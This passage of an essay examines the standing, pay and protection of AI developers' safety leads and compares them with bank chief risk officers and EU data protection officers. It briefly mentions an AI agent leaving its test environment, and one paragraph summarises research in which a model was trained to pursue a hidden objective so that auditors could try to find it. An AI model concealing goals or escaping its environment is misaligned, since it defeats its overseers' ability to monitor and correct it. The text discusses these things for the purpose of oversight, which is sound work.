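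Companies have offered some researchers far more. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received such offers and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. No comparable offer for a safety post has become public. The comparison is rough, because it sets offers to a few highly sought-after people against the opening offer for a single job, and what OpenAI agreed to pay Dylan Scandinaro is unknown.

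High pay does not prove high standing either, because a company may have to pay more for a job that few qualified people want. Altman warned applicants that this would be "a stressful job", Fortune reported, and the post had been empty for most of a year. Conversely, a safety researcher who cares about the subject may accept less than a product manager with the same experience.

### Promotion and bonuses

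None of the six companies appears to have published promotion or bonus criteria that count work on AI safety. The nearest precedent is in computer security. In 2024, after hackers had broken into its email systems, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on meeting security targets. It also added security to every employee's performance review. A developer could do the same for AI safety, which might help a safety lead more than a raise would, because product managers would lose money by ignoring the lead.

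Promotion rates would be better evidence of the standing of safety work than any written criterion. Suppose a company promotes 15% of its mid-level researchers each year but only 8% of its mid-level safety staff. After five years, 56% of the researchers who stayed would have been promoted, compared with 34% of the safety staff. A gap that looks small in any one year would leave safety staff with fewer senior allies. Developers have these figures and could publish them without revealing secrets.

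### Staff

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, with each person counted once. In the answers published in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" staff, all working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing restrictions. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people were in them, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving headcounts.

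Former employees are the other source of staffing figures. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024. That would have been less than 2% of the company, which had well over 1,000 employees by then. But he was counting from memory after he had left, and he included only people working on the safety of future, highly capable systems. Adding the staff who made existing products safer would have made the share larger.

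Job titles can also mislead, because a company can inflate its safety headcount by renaming the team that filters abusive messages. It would be more useful to compare the number of people who test models for severe dangers and report to the safety lead with the number who build those models.

### Computing power

No frontier developer publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety, and OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team remains the best-known figure. The share is hard to measure partly because developers must decide what counts as safety work. For example, a developer with 10,000 research chips might use 200 to study how models work and test them for dangerous abilities, 300 for safeguards and monitoring, and 1,000 for training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful and less willing to assist with crimes. The safety share is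 2% if only the first use counts, 5% if the second does too, and 15% if all three do.

The share of computing power that OpenAI devotes to safety depends heavily on whether monitoring its most capable models counts as safety work. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that a piece of work needs, OpenAI could truthfully say that a sixth of the total went to safety, even if its safety researchers had no chips for experiments of their own.

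Annual totals also don't show whether chips were available just before a launch, when the safety team most needs them. Comparing how long the safety lead and the head of research wait on average to run a test would show more about the safety lead's standing than the yearly share does.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

Two interview studies describe how technology companies treated similar work a few years ago. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, meaning efforts to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe for the people they affect. The researchers asked them what hindered this work, what helped it, and what their organisations would look like if it went well.

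Many interviewees described responsible AI work that began only after bad publicity or a customer's complaint. Some did this work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews. The measures their companies cared about, such as revenue and product use, did not capture prevented harms. Interviewees hoped that responsible AI would eventually be among the product teams' own goals, so that it would no longer depend on volunteers.

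For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people, whom they called "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices that nobody was obliged to adopt. They identified three main obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Managers set goals in numbers, which ethics staff could seldom supply. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these employees relied on. People who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups.

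The third obstacle is easy to recognise in the rapid turnover of OpenAI's heads of preparedness.

Both studies are small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. The interviewees mostly dealt with problems such as bias in existing products, often at companies that did not train the most advanced models. Frontier developers now have teams that test for catastrophic dangers, and their published policies require these tests. A safety researcher at Anthropic in 2026 is unlikely to be doing the work as an unpaid extra, but pressure from product launches has probably grown.

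No similar study of safety staff at frontier developers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such a study would be valuable, especially if researchers also interviewed product staff of the same rank and asked both groups what had counted in their last performance review. Researchers would have difficulty finding volunteers after the October dismissals at OpenAI.

### Why a good year proves so little

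Even a manager who wants to reward good safety work would struggle to recognise it from an accident-free record. Suppose that a careful safety lead would allow a serious accident in 2% of releases and a careless one in 4%, and that the company makes four releases a year. The careful lead has a 92% chance of a year without a serious accident, and the careless one has an 85% chance. A manager who initially thought the lead equally likely to be careful or careless would be only 52% confident that the lead was careful after one such year. After five such years the manager would be 60% confident, but none of OpenAI's recent heads of preparedness held the post for even one year.

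Delays, by contrast, are obvious at once. If the lead holds a release for three weeks, the sales department can calculate the lost revenue, but nobody can calculate the harm from an accident that might otherwise have happened. The lead may also find nothing wrong. The delay could still have been sensible, as a medical scan can be worth having when it finds no tumour, but it will look like a waste on a list of the year's achievements.

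Many companies also ask an employee's colleagues for their opinions before rating the employee. If five colleagues give the safety lead 4.5 out of five, and three product managers whose launches the lead held up give 2, the average is about 3.6. If only those with a 4 or more receive the full bonus, the lead misses out on it because three managers gave low marks to someone for doing the job.

Leaving the three managers out would also be unfair, because they may know that the lead lost their test results, ignored their emails or announced the hold an hour before the launch, and such a lead deserves a poor mark. It would be better to ask them factual questions, such as when the lead first warned them and whether the lead explained what evidence would end the hold. The company could collect their answers before anyone knows whether the hold will stand, while the managers are less angry.

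### Measures that could replace opinions

If a safety lead is rated on how many problems the team finds before release, the lead can score well by reporting forty trivial faults and neglecting one that would take months to investigate. Preventing problems can also lower the lead's rating. If the lead persuades researchers to fix a weakness early in training, the team has one fewer problem to find at the end. Weighting each problem by its seriousness helps only if someone other than the lead assigns the weights.

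The proportion of tests finished on time is even easier to improve without making anyone safer, because a team can drop the slowest tests or set itself a later deadline. The choice of deadline also matters. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside experts finished their safety tests of its flagship model only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for a period. Those tests could all have been on time for the public release and still too late for any danger that arose internally, as the attack on Hugging Face later did.

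Even a safety test finished on time may cover a slightly different model from the one released. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that its summary of the model had not mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but a rating based on completed tests would be the same if they had been important.

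Outside experts can assess the quality of a safety lead's work, which a count cannot measure. They could read a sample of the lead's reports and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Their judgement is less useful if the company chooses them, pays them and controls what they publish. OpenAI told the institute that it pays some evaluators regardless of their findings, but that it has the final say over how its own safety reports describe their work. Evaluators also need its permission to publish results from before a release. METR published its findings after OpenAI reviewed them, and stated that OpenAI's edits had not changed its conclusions. A board committee would have to choose the experts who rate a safety lead, because the lead could pick friends and a head of research could pick people who rarely support delays.

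Another approach is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the safety team finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. A company that repeated such exercises would learn how good its testers were, and whether they had enough access, without waiting for an accident. However, testers may prepare for the kinds of flaw that people like to plant, while real dangers take other forms.

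Two teams can also test the same model separately. Suppose the first finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems, so the model probably has around 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving roughly five undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

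The method fails if the teams compare notes beforehand. If 14 problems appear on both lists instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 21, and the teams seem to have found them all. Their rating would improve even though their testing had not. The estimate is also too low when some problems are so hard to find that neither team has a real chance, and those may be the most dangerous.

A company could use several of these measures together, so that cheating on one would show up in another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests not tying much of the lead's pay to any of them. The measures would serve better as evidence for a yearly discussion between the lead and a board committee, with the lead's salary fixed whatever the result.

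### Outside ratings of the companies

Outsiders also rate the companies, mostly on their published rules. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, not including Microsoft, and uses 37 indicators in six subjects. Seven experts gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. The grades are based largely on public documents and news reports, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey.

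| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |
| xAI | F | D | 1.0 |

The governance grade covers less than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute scored the whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria and gave the experts the results. Every company scored zero for monitoring retaliation against the person who complained in the year after an investigation. The institute considers it good practice to have an anonymous survey in which at least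 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine companies' entries mentions such a survey.

The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant to the safety lead because it covers who makes decisions about risk and who can challenge them. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, and it could not tell which body there can stop a release that executives want.

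SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looks only at the frameworks but in greater detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft received 25% for a related post it had not described in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

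Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. On governance it would reach 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any part of the assessment. They suggest this may be because companies can take governance methods from older industries, whereas some of the science needed to measure AI risk does not exist yet. If they are right, a safety lead's weak position is among the easier problems to fix.

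Both ratings reward what companies write down. Anthropic deserves credit for describing its officer's duties, but it has not disclosed who can remove the officer, and its high score does not depend on this. Another developer could raise its score by giving a similar title to someone with no influence, while a company with a powerful safety lead but a short framework would score badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that it may undervalue their safety culture. In its survey, it asks companies about the purpose and size of their safety teams, but not how they pay or rate those teams.

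The ratings also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its index still lists Johannes Heidecke as the leader of OpenAI's safety teams and does not reflect the merger with research, the attack on Hugging Face or the October dismissals. SaferAI's study predates Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, though SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

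Small differences between grades mean little. The institute's report lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in a table and as a C+ in the text. The institute could learn more by asking each company who wrote the safety lead's last performance rating, whether any of the lead's bonus depended on a launch, and how long the safety team had waited for computing power before the latest release. If a company refused to answer, the institute could publish the refusal in its index.

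## Chief risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety lead's. Traders and lending managers want to take risks that earn money, and the officer must estimate how much the bank could lose and object if the amount is too high. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries have written rules about who may appoint, pay and dismiss this officer. Economists have compared the losses of banks that gave their risk officers high standing with those of banks that did not.

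Suppose an investment fund wants to borrow $2 billion from a bank to buy shares in five companies. The bank's sales staff want the fees. The risk officer's staff calculate what the bank would lose if the shares lost half their value in a week, compare that loss with the limit for a single customer, and ask the fund for more collateral. The three lines model puts the sales staff in the first line and the risk officer in the second.

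### The rules that protect the post

The most influential rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and strengthened the parts on risk management. *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of the committee's new consolidated draft, has the same provisions on the risk officer. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a shorter rule, *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), for bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets of $100 billion or more. The table compares this rule with the Basel Committee's draft.

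| Question | Basel Committee | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the officer? | The board or its risk committee must approve | The company must appoint one; nothing on dismissal |
| Who rates and pays them? | The board or its risk committee reviews and approves both | Pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk |
| Who sets their budget? | The board or its risk committee approves it | Nothing specific |
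| To whom do they report? | The board or its risk committee | Both the risk committee and the chief executive |
| What happens after a removal? | The bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Nothing specific |
| Can they hold another post? | In principle no other senior executive post, and no responsibility for revenue | Nothing specific |

Under the Basel text, a chief executive can probably still suggest whom to hire as chief risk officer and draft the officer's performance review, but the directors have to agree. Anyone who wants to remove an officer for refusing a profitable deal must explain the decision to people outside the bank. The officer should also be able to meet the directors without executives present.

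The Committee is cautious about letting the chief risk officer approve individual loans, because someone who has approved a loan may be reluctant to criticise it later. It notes that some banks prefer to give the officer only a veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer faces the same problem, because the officer signs the company's Risk Reports and would have to admit a mistake to raise the alarm afterwards.

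The Basel guidance has no legal force, and each country decides how to apply it (Basel Committee, 2026). The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) makes nearly the same wording on dismissal, pay and budget binding. The central bank's *Other Notifications* (2011) also requires banks to report the dismissal or suspension of any risk, compliance or internal audit employee and give the reason. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in October 2026, the company would have had to explain three dismissals to a regulator, but not necessarily reveal its secrets to the public.

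Other countries have focused on pay and targets. The Central Bank of the UAE forbids banks to base the officer's pay on the results of any department that takes risks. India's central bank forbids them to give the officer business targets or have the officer report to a business unit, according to Lele's *RBI prescribes rules for chief risk officers in banks*. These rules address the problem in Landier and colleagues' model, in which a risk manager who gains from risky deals becomes more willing to approve them.

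The Federal Reserve's rule has no provision on dismissal, so it would allow a chief executive to dismiss the officer without a vote of the directors. The risk committee must receive the officer's reports at least every quarter, so it would probably notice soon, but only after the dismissal.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The Basel Committee has kept its rules on chief risk officers. In February 2026 it began consulting on a consolidated draft that cuts the volume of its guidance by about 75% and is not meant to introduce new expectations. The consultation closed in June.

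The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued "heightened standards" in 2014. These fill the gap in the Federal Reserve's rule by requiring the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of a bank's most senior risk executive. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for applying the standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks* reported that the number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* gives a fall from 31 to five, but it counts organisations, some of which presumably own several banks. The OCC does not seem to have published a final version.

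The OCC considers the standards too burdensome for medium-sized banks and expects those it exempts to design suitable arrangements of their own. It could still apply the standards to an unusually complex or risky smaller bank. The Federal Reserve's rule may still cover the parent companies, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*. So the risk officer of a $300 billion bank would probably still report to directors but lose the clearest regulatory protection against dismissal by the chief executive.

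A second change affects what bank examiners can do about a weak risk officer. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a rule, effective in November, that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the rule also limits how far back examiners may look. According to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026), examiners can formally demand a correction only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if an imprudent practice has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. For anything less serious they can make an informal observation, which the bank need not report to its board.

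Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's risk officer avoids arguments with the head of trading, who has a say in the officer's bonus. The bank has not yet lost money. Under the final OCC/FDIC rule, the examiner must either predict material harm, find a specific law that the arrangement breaks, or settle for an observation that the directors may never see. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement* (2026) notes that the definition of financial harm draws on every component of the standard US bank rating except management. It defends the rule by arguing that examiners had been inconsistent and had relied on subjective judgements. That may be true, but judging whether a risk officer is independent will always be somewhat subjective, and the judgement is most useful before losses occur.

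### Banks with powerful risk officers

In 1994 only 40% of large US banks had a chief risk officer or an equivalent. By 2008 all of them did, but many still came close to collapse. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), the source of these figures, therefore examines how much standing the officer had as well as whether a bank had one.

The study covers 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. It rates each bank's risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009 with an index built from six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer ranks as an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay. The other two concern the board's risk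 committee: whether any of its independent directors has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than average. A statistical method combines the six into one number, weighting them by how they vary together rather than by a judgment of their importance.

The main outcome in Ellul and Yerramilli's study is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%.

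Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis. An index one standard deviation higher, a moderately large difference between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk in the following year, depending on the method. In the typical case, this would reduce the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a worthwhile but limited improvement.

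Some results were weaker. Banks with a high index at first seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more flexibly for bank size. These banks did not hold significantly more or fewer derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) for trading.

US companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so for the index Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume that a risk officer outside the top five earned slightly less than the fifth. More importantly for safety leads, none of the index's six facts covers who can dismiss the officer or whom the officer reports to. The study supports giving a risk officer high rank and an active board committee, but it did not test protection from dismissal.

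### Careful banks may do both

A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so its lower losses may not be due to the officer. A bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a powerful officer to manage them, which would make such officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian debt crisis of 1998 to test whether banks tended to hire strong risk officers to match their risks. If so, the banks that did worst in 1998 should have strengthened their risk management most in the following years. Instead, those banks had weaker risk management than others afterwards and showed no sign of catching up. Part of the difference in losses is therefore probably due to the character of the bank.

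To remove the effect of lasting differences between banks, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years. Tail risk was still lower after years in which the index was higher. But this comparison does not account for changes in a bank's appetite for risk. A new chief executive who wants less risk might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year.

They therefore looked for a reason to strengthen risk management that did not depend on a bank's own appetite for risk. For each bank, they took the average rise in the index among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, and used it to predict the bank's own index after 2000. Higher predicted values still went with lower tail risk. The method works only if similar banks do not influence each other's risks in other ways. That is debatable, because a 1999 change in US banking law may have altered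 both the risk management and the business of every bank in a size group. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing appetites for risk cannot explain the whole result.

The results were less clear when the study separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. Higher relative pay before the crisis was linked mainly to higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were linked mainly to better board oversight. Neither pay nor oversight was significantly linked to tail risk when the study compared each bank with itself over time. The study is therefore not evidence that a developer would become safer simply by doubling its safety lead's salary.

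### The reporting line, and a contrary result

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that US banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More general measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly not associated with better results and were sometimes associated with worse ones.

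This comparison is the closest evidence on whether a safety lead should report to the board, but it has limits. Share returns and profits measure how well the owners did, which depends only partly on how much risk the bank took. The crisis was also a single event, and careful boards may have been more likely to want the officer to report to them. The comparison also doesn't settle whether two reporting lines, which the Federal Reserve now requires, are better than one.

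Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues. Loans had lower default rates at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the pay of the five best-paid executives. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's own results, and default rates measure how the loans performed, whereas share prices also reflect investors' moods.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later caused trouble. It offers two explanations. Many of the new officers believed their job was to help shareholders earn more from risk, and saw derivatives as a good way to do it. Managers on the trading side may also have become less careful once someone else was responsible for caution.

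The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Pernell and colleagues examine what happened when a bank created the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli mainly compare more and less powerful versions of it. An officer with a title but little standing could easily give traders a false sense of security without stopping anything. The first explanation is harder to set aside, because a powerful officer who believes in the risky product may do more harm than a weak one. Similarly, whoever appoints a safety lead at an AI developer also chooses what that person believes about AI, and changing whom the lead reports to does not correct a mistaken belief.

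### HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about a dangerous sales culture and overly fast growth, and that Crosby had replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk. Crosby denied dismissing him for his warnings. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated at the bank's request and rejected Moore's claims. Moore took HBOS to an employment tribunal and settled.

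HBOS nearly failed in 2008 and needed public money. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the bank's risk departments had lower status than its profit-making divisions. Moore was only partly right about what followed, since the worst losses came from lending to companies and his best-known criticisms concerned sales to ordinary customers. Under the later Basel guidance, a bank that removed its chief risk officer this way would have to announce it and explain its reasons to the supervisor. That rule might not cover someone in Moore's post, which ranked below chief risk officer, but Bahrain's rule on the dismissal of risk staff would.

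Credit Suisse's chief risk officer, Lara Warner, was senior enough to sit on the executive board, but the bank still lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a handful of shares, could not pay what it owed in March 2021. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos the previous year. A law firm that investigated for the board found that both the business and the risk staff had repeatedly seen Archegos exceed its limits and had failed to make it reduce its bets or provide enough collateral. Warner lost her job in April.

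Protecting the chief risk officer from dismissal would have done little for Credit Suisse, because she apparently never opposed the decision that mattered. Her staff had the information but did not raise it forcefully enough. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case. Limits existed on paper, but someone in the business could keep negotiating with an important client while the risk staff waited.

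Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta left the role in April and Kim Olson joined in late December, according to Brasseur (2023). The bank's other senior risk managers shared the work in between. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review found that during 2022 the bank had changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model, which made the danger look smaller without reducing it. A chief risk officer would have been the natural person to object to that change.

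But the bank had bought most of those bonds while the post was filled, so the vacancy did not create the danger. The vacancy did mean that nobody senior enough was there to insist on dealing with the danger while there was still time. The Federal Reserve's rule requires a large bank to have a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one and does not require the bank to report a vacancy. In June 2023 Sean Casten, a Democratic member of Congress, introduced a bill that would make banks notify their regulators of a vacancy, but it does not seem to have become law. OpenAI left its post of head of preparedness empty for longer than the bank went without a risk officer.

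### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

A risk officer can check many predictions within a year. Suppose a trading desk estimates that it will lose more than $50 million on only one day in a hundred. In a year of about 250 trading days, losses should exceed that amount two or three times. If they exceed it twelve times, the estimate was almost certainly wrong, and the officer can show this to directors who know no mathematics. The Basel Committee expects banks to make such comparisons regularly. A safety lead at an AI developer may think there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, but has no similar record to check that estimate against, because no such catastrophe has happened.

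Banks and AI developers are more alike in this respect than they seem. A bank can learn little from daily losses about a crisis that comes once in a generation, which is why so many risk officers were wrong in 2007. AI developers also have small failures to learn from, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a user getting past a safeguard. A developer could ask its safety lead to predict how often these will happen after each release, then compare the prediction with the actual number. That would show whether the lead is good at judging ordinary failures, but not whether they can judge the risk of a disaster.

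A bigger difference is who bears the loss. When a bank lends badly, its shareholders lose first. The banks with strong risk management in Ellul and Yerramilli's study were also more profitable, so their owners had a financial reason to want a powerful risk officer. If an AI model helped somebody spread a dangerous virus, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. A board that represents only shareholders might therefore protect a chief safety officer less well than a bank's board protects its risk officer. Requiring board approval for a dismissal should offer more protection at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a nonprofit or a trust chooses directors, provided those directors act independently.

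Banks also have a supervisor who can inspect the books, demand changes and ask a departing risk officer what happened. AI developers have no supervisor with powers as broad, but several of the Basel Committee's protections would work without one. A developer's board could decide now that the safety lead's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal need its approval, that it will meet the lead in private every quarter, and that it will announce any removal. These steps would not require a new law or reveal how a model works.

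The ban on a second executive post would be harder for AI developers to adopt. In a large bank, it would rule out the mix of research and safety duties that Jared Kaplan has had at Anthropic, Mia Glaese at OpenAI and Alexandr Wang at Meta. The companies could reply that few people understand frontier models and that most of those who do have helped build them. Banks have a milder form of this problem. They let staff move between business and risk roles, but the Committee advises against having risk managers oversee activities they used to run. An AI developer could follow that advice by making an experienced researcher its safety lead and having someone else judge the models that the researcher helped train.

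### What experts and auditors could add

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and six colleagues sent 50 statements about what AI developers should do to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that respondents on average agreed with every statement, including that developers should have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. Support was strongest, at 98%, for technical and procedural steps such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

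The survey is evidence that people who study AI governance found the idea of a risk officer uncontroversial. It is weak evidence that the post works, since the respondents had no more data from AI developers than anyone else. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and people who think little of safety rules were probably under-represented. Agreeing that the post should exist was also easy, since even a chief executive could do so and still keep the right to dismiss whoever filled it.

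Schuett makes a more detailed argument for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also first published in 2023. He argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive complaints from employees who do not trust their managers. He also thinks developers should adopt methods that older industries use before inventing their own.

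Such auditors could help a safety lead in ways that a board meeting cannot. They could compare the evaluators' written results with the summary the directors received, to find warnings that had been left out. They could also check whether the lead's rating or budget had fallen after a delayed release. At Credit Suisse, an auditor who listed every customer above its limit, and how long each had been above it, would have given the board a reason to ask about Archegos.

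Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that executives can win the auditors over, and that auditors are only useful if they can recognise bad practices. Recognising them is hard at an AI developer, where an auditor trained in accounting might confirm that every required test was run without noticing that the tests were too easy. Large banks had internal auditors throughout the period when HBOS and Credit Suisse got into trouble. Auditors also report after the work they examine, often months later, so their reports can more easily protect the next safety lead who objects to a release than the one who is objecting now.

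## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Most large AI developers already employ a data protection officer in Europe, whom the law protects much as the Basel Committee wants banks to protect their risk officers. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has required companies to appoint one if their main business involves monitoring people regularly on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive information, such as health records. A chatbot company that stores millions of Europeans' conversations will usually need one.

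### The data protection officer

If a product team wants to train its next model on users' conversations, the company must involve the officer early. The officer advises on whether the plan is lawful and how to assess the risk to users, then checks what the company actually does. The officer is also the regulator's contact.

Under Article 38 of the GDPR, a company must ensure that its data protection officer "does not receive any instructions" about how to do the job, so a chief executive may not order the officer to find a plan lawful. The officer may not be "dismissed or penalised" for performing their tasks, and must report directly to the "highest management level". The company must also provide the necessary resources and access to the data. A company that breaches these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

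European regulators' 2017 *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers* count a blocked promotion, a withheld benefit, or even the threat of a penalty as being "penalised". This matters because, in the earlier worked example, protection from dismissal did little for a safety lead whose rating the chief executive still wrote. The GDPR in principle protects against both dismissal and a punitive rating, though an officer would find it hard to prove that a mediocre rating was a punishment.

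The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Leistritz* (2022) that a country may go beyond the GDPR and allow companies to dismiss a data protection officer only for just cause, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The country may not, however, force companies to keep an officer who is unqualified or does the job badly. The case came from Germany, where just cause means something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. Leistritz, a German engineering company, employed a lawyer who led its legal team and was also its data protection officer. It gave her notice in July 2018, about six months after she started, because it was restructuring and wanted an outside provider to do the work. After the EU ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court held the notice invalid.

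Without the German rule, Leistritz might well have won. The GDPR forbids dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but a company that is reorganising can nearly always offer another reason. A law for safety leads that copied only the GDPR's wording would have the same weakness. A safety lead who lost the post through reassignment or reorganisation, as OpenAI's heads of preparedness did, would have to prove their superiors' motives.

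*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer whom the chipmaker X-FAB removed because of a conflict of interest with his role as chair of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. The Court of Justice said that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. It left the German courts to decide whether his did, and the Federal Labour Court accepted the removal.

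A similar test for safety leads would be whether they also decide which models the company builds and how. Like the banks' ban on a second executive post, it would probably rule out Kaplan, Glaese and Wang. But an employer could also use such a test against an officer, by tolerating a conflict while the officer is agreeable and citing it later as grounds for removal. X-FAB's officer had held both roles for more than two years before the company removed him.

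### An adviser without a veto

A data protection officer has no power to block a company's plans. If the officer advises that training on users' conversations would be unlawful, management can still go ahead. The 2017 guidelines recommend that the company record why it rejected the advice and let the officer raise the objection with top management. Only the regulator or a court can order the company to stop. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its AI on European users' posts after the Irish regulator asked it to.

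This arrangement works because the regulator can act on what the officer knows. The European Commission has had a comparable power under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a serious, large-scale risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Commission can act on a safety lead's advice only if it learns of that advice. If a safety lead had the same protections as a data protection officer, they could give unwelcome advice without fear, but the company could still ignore it.

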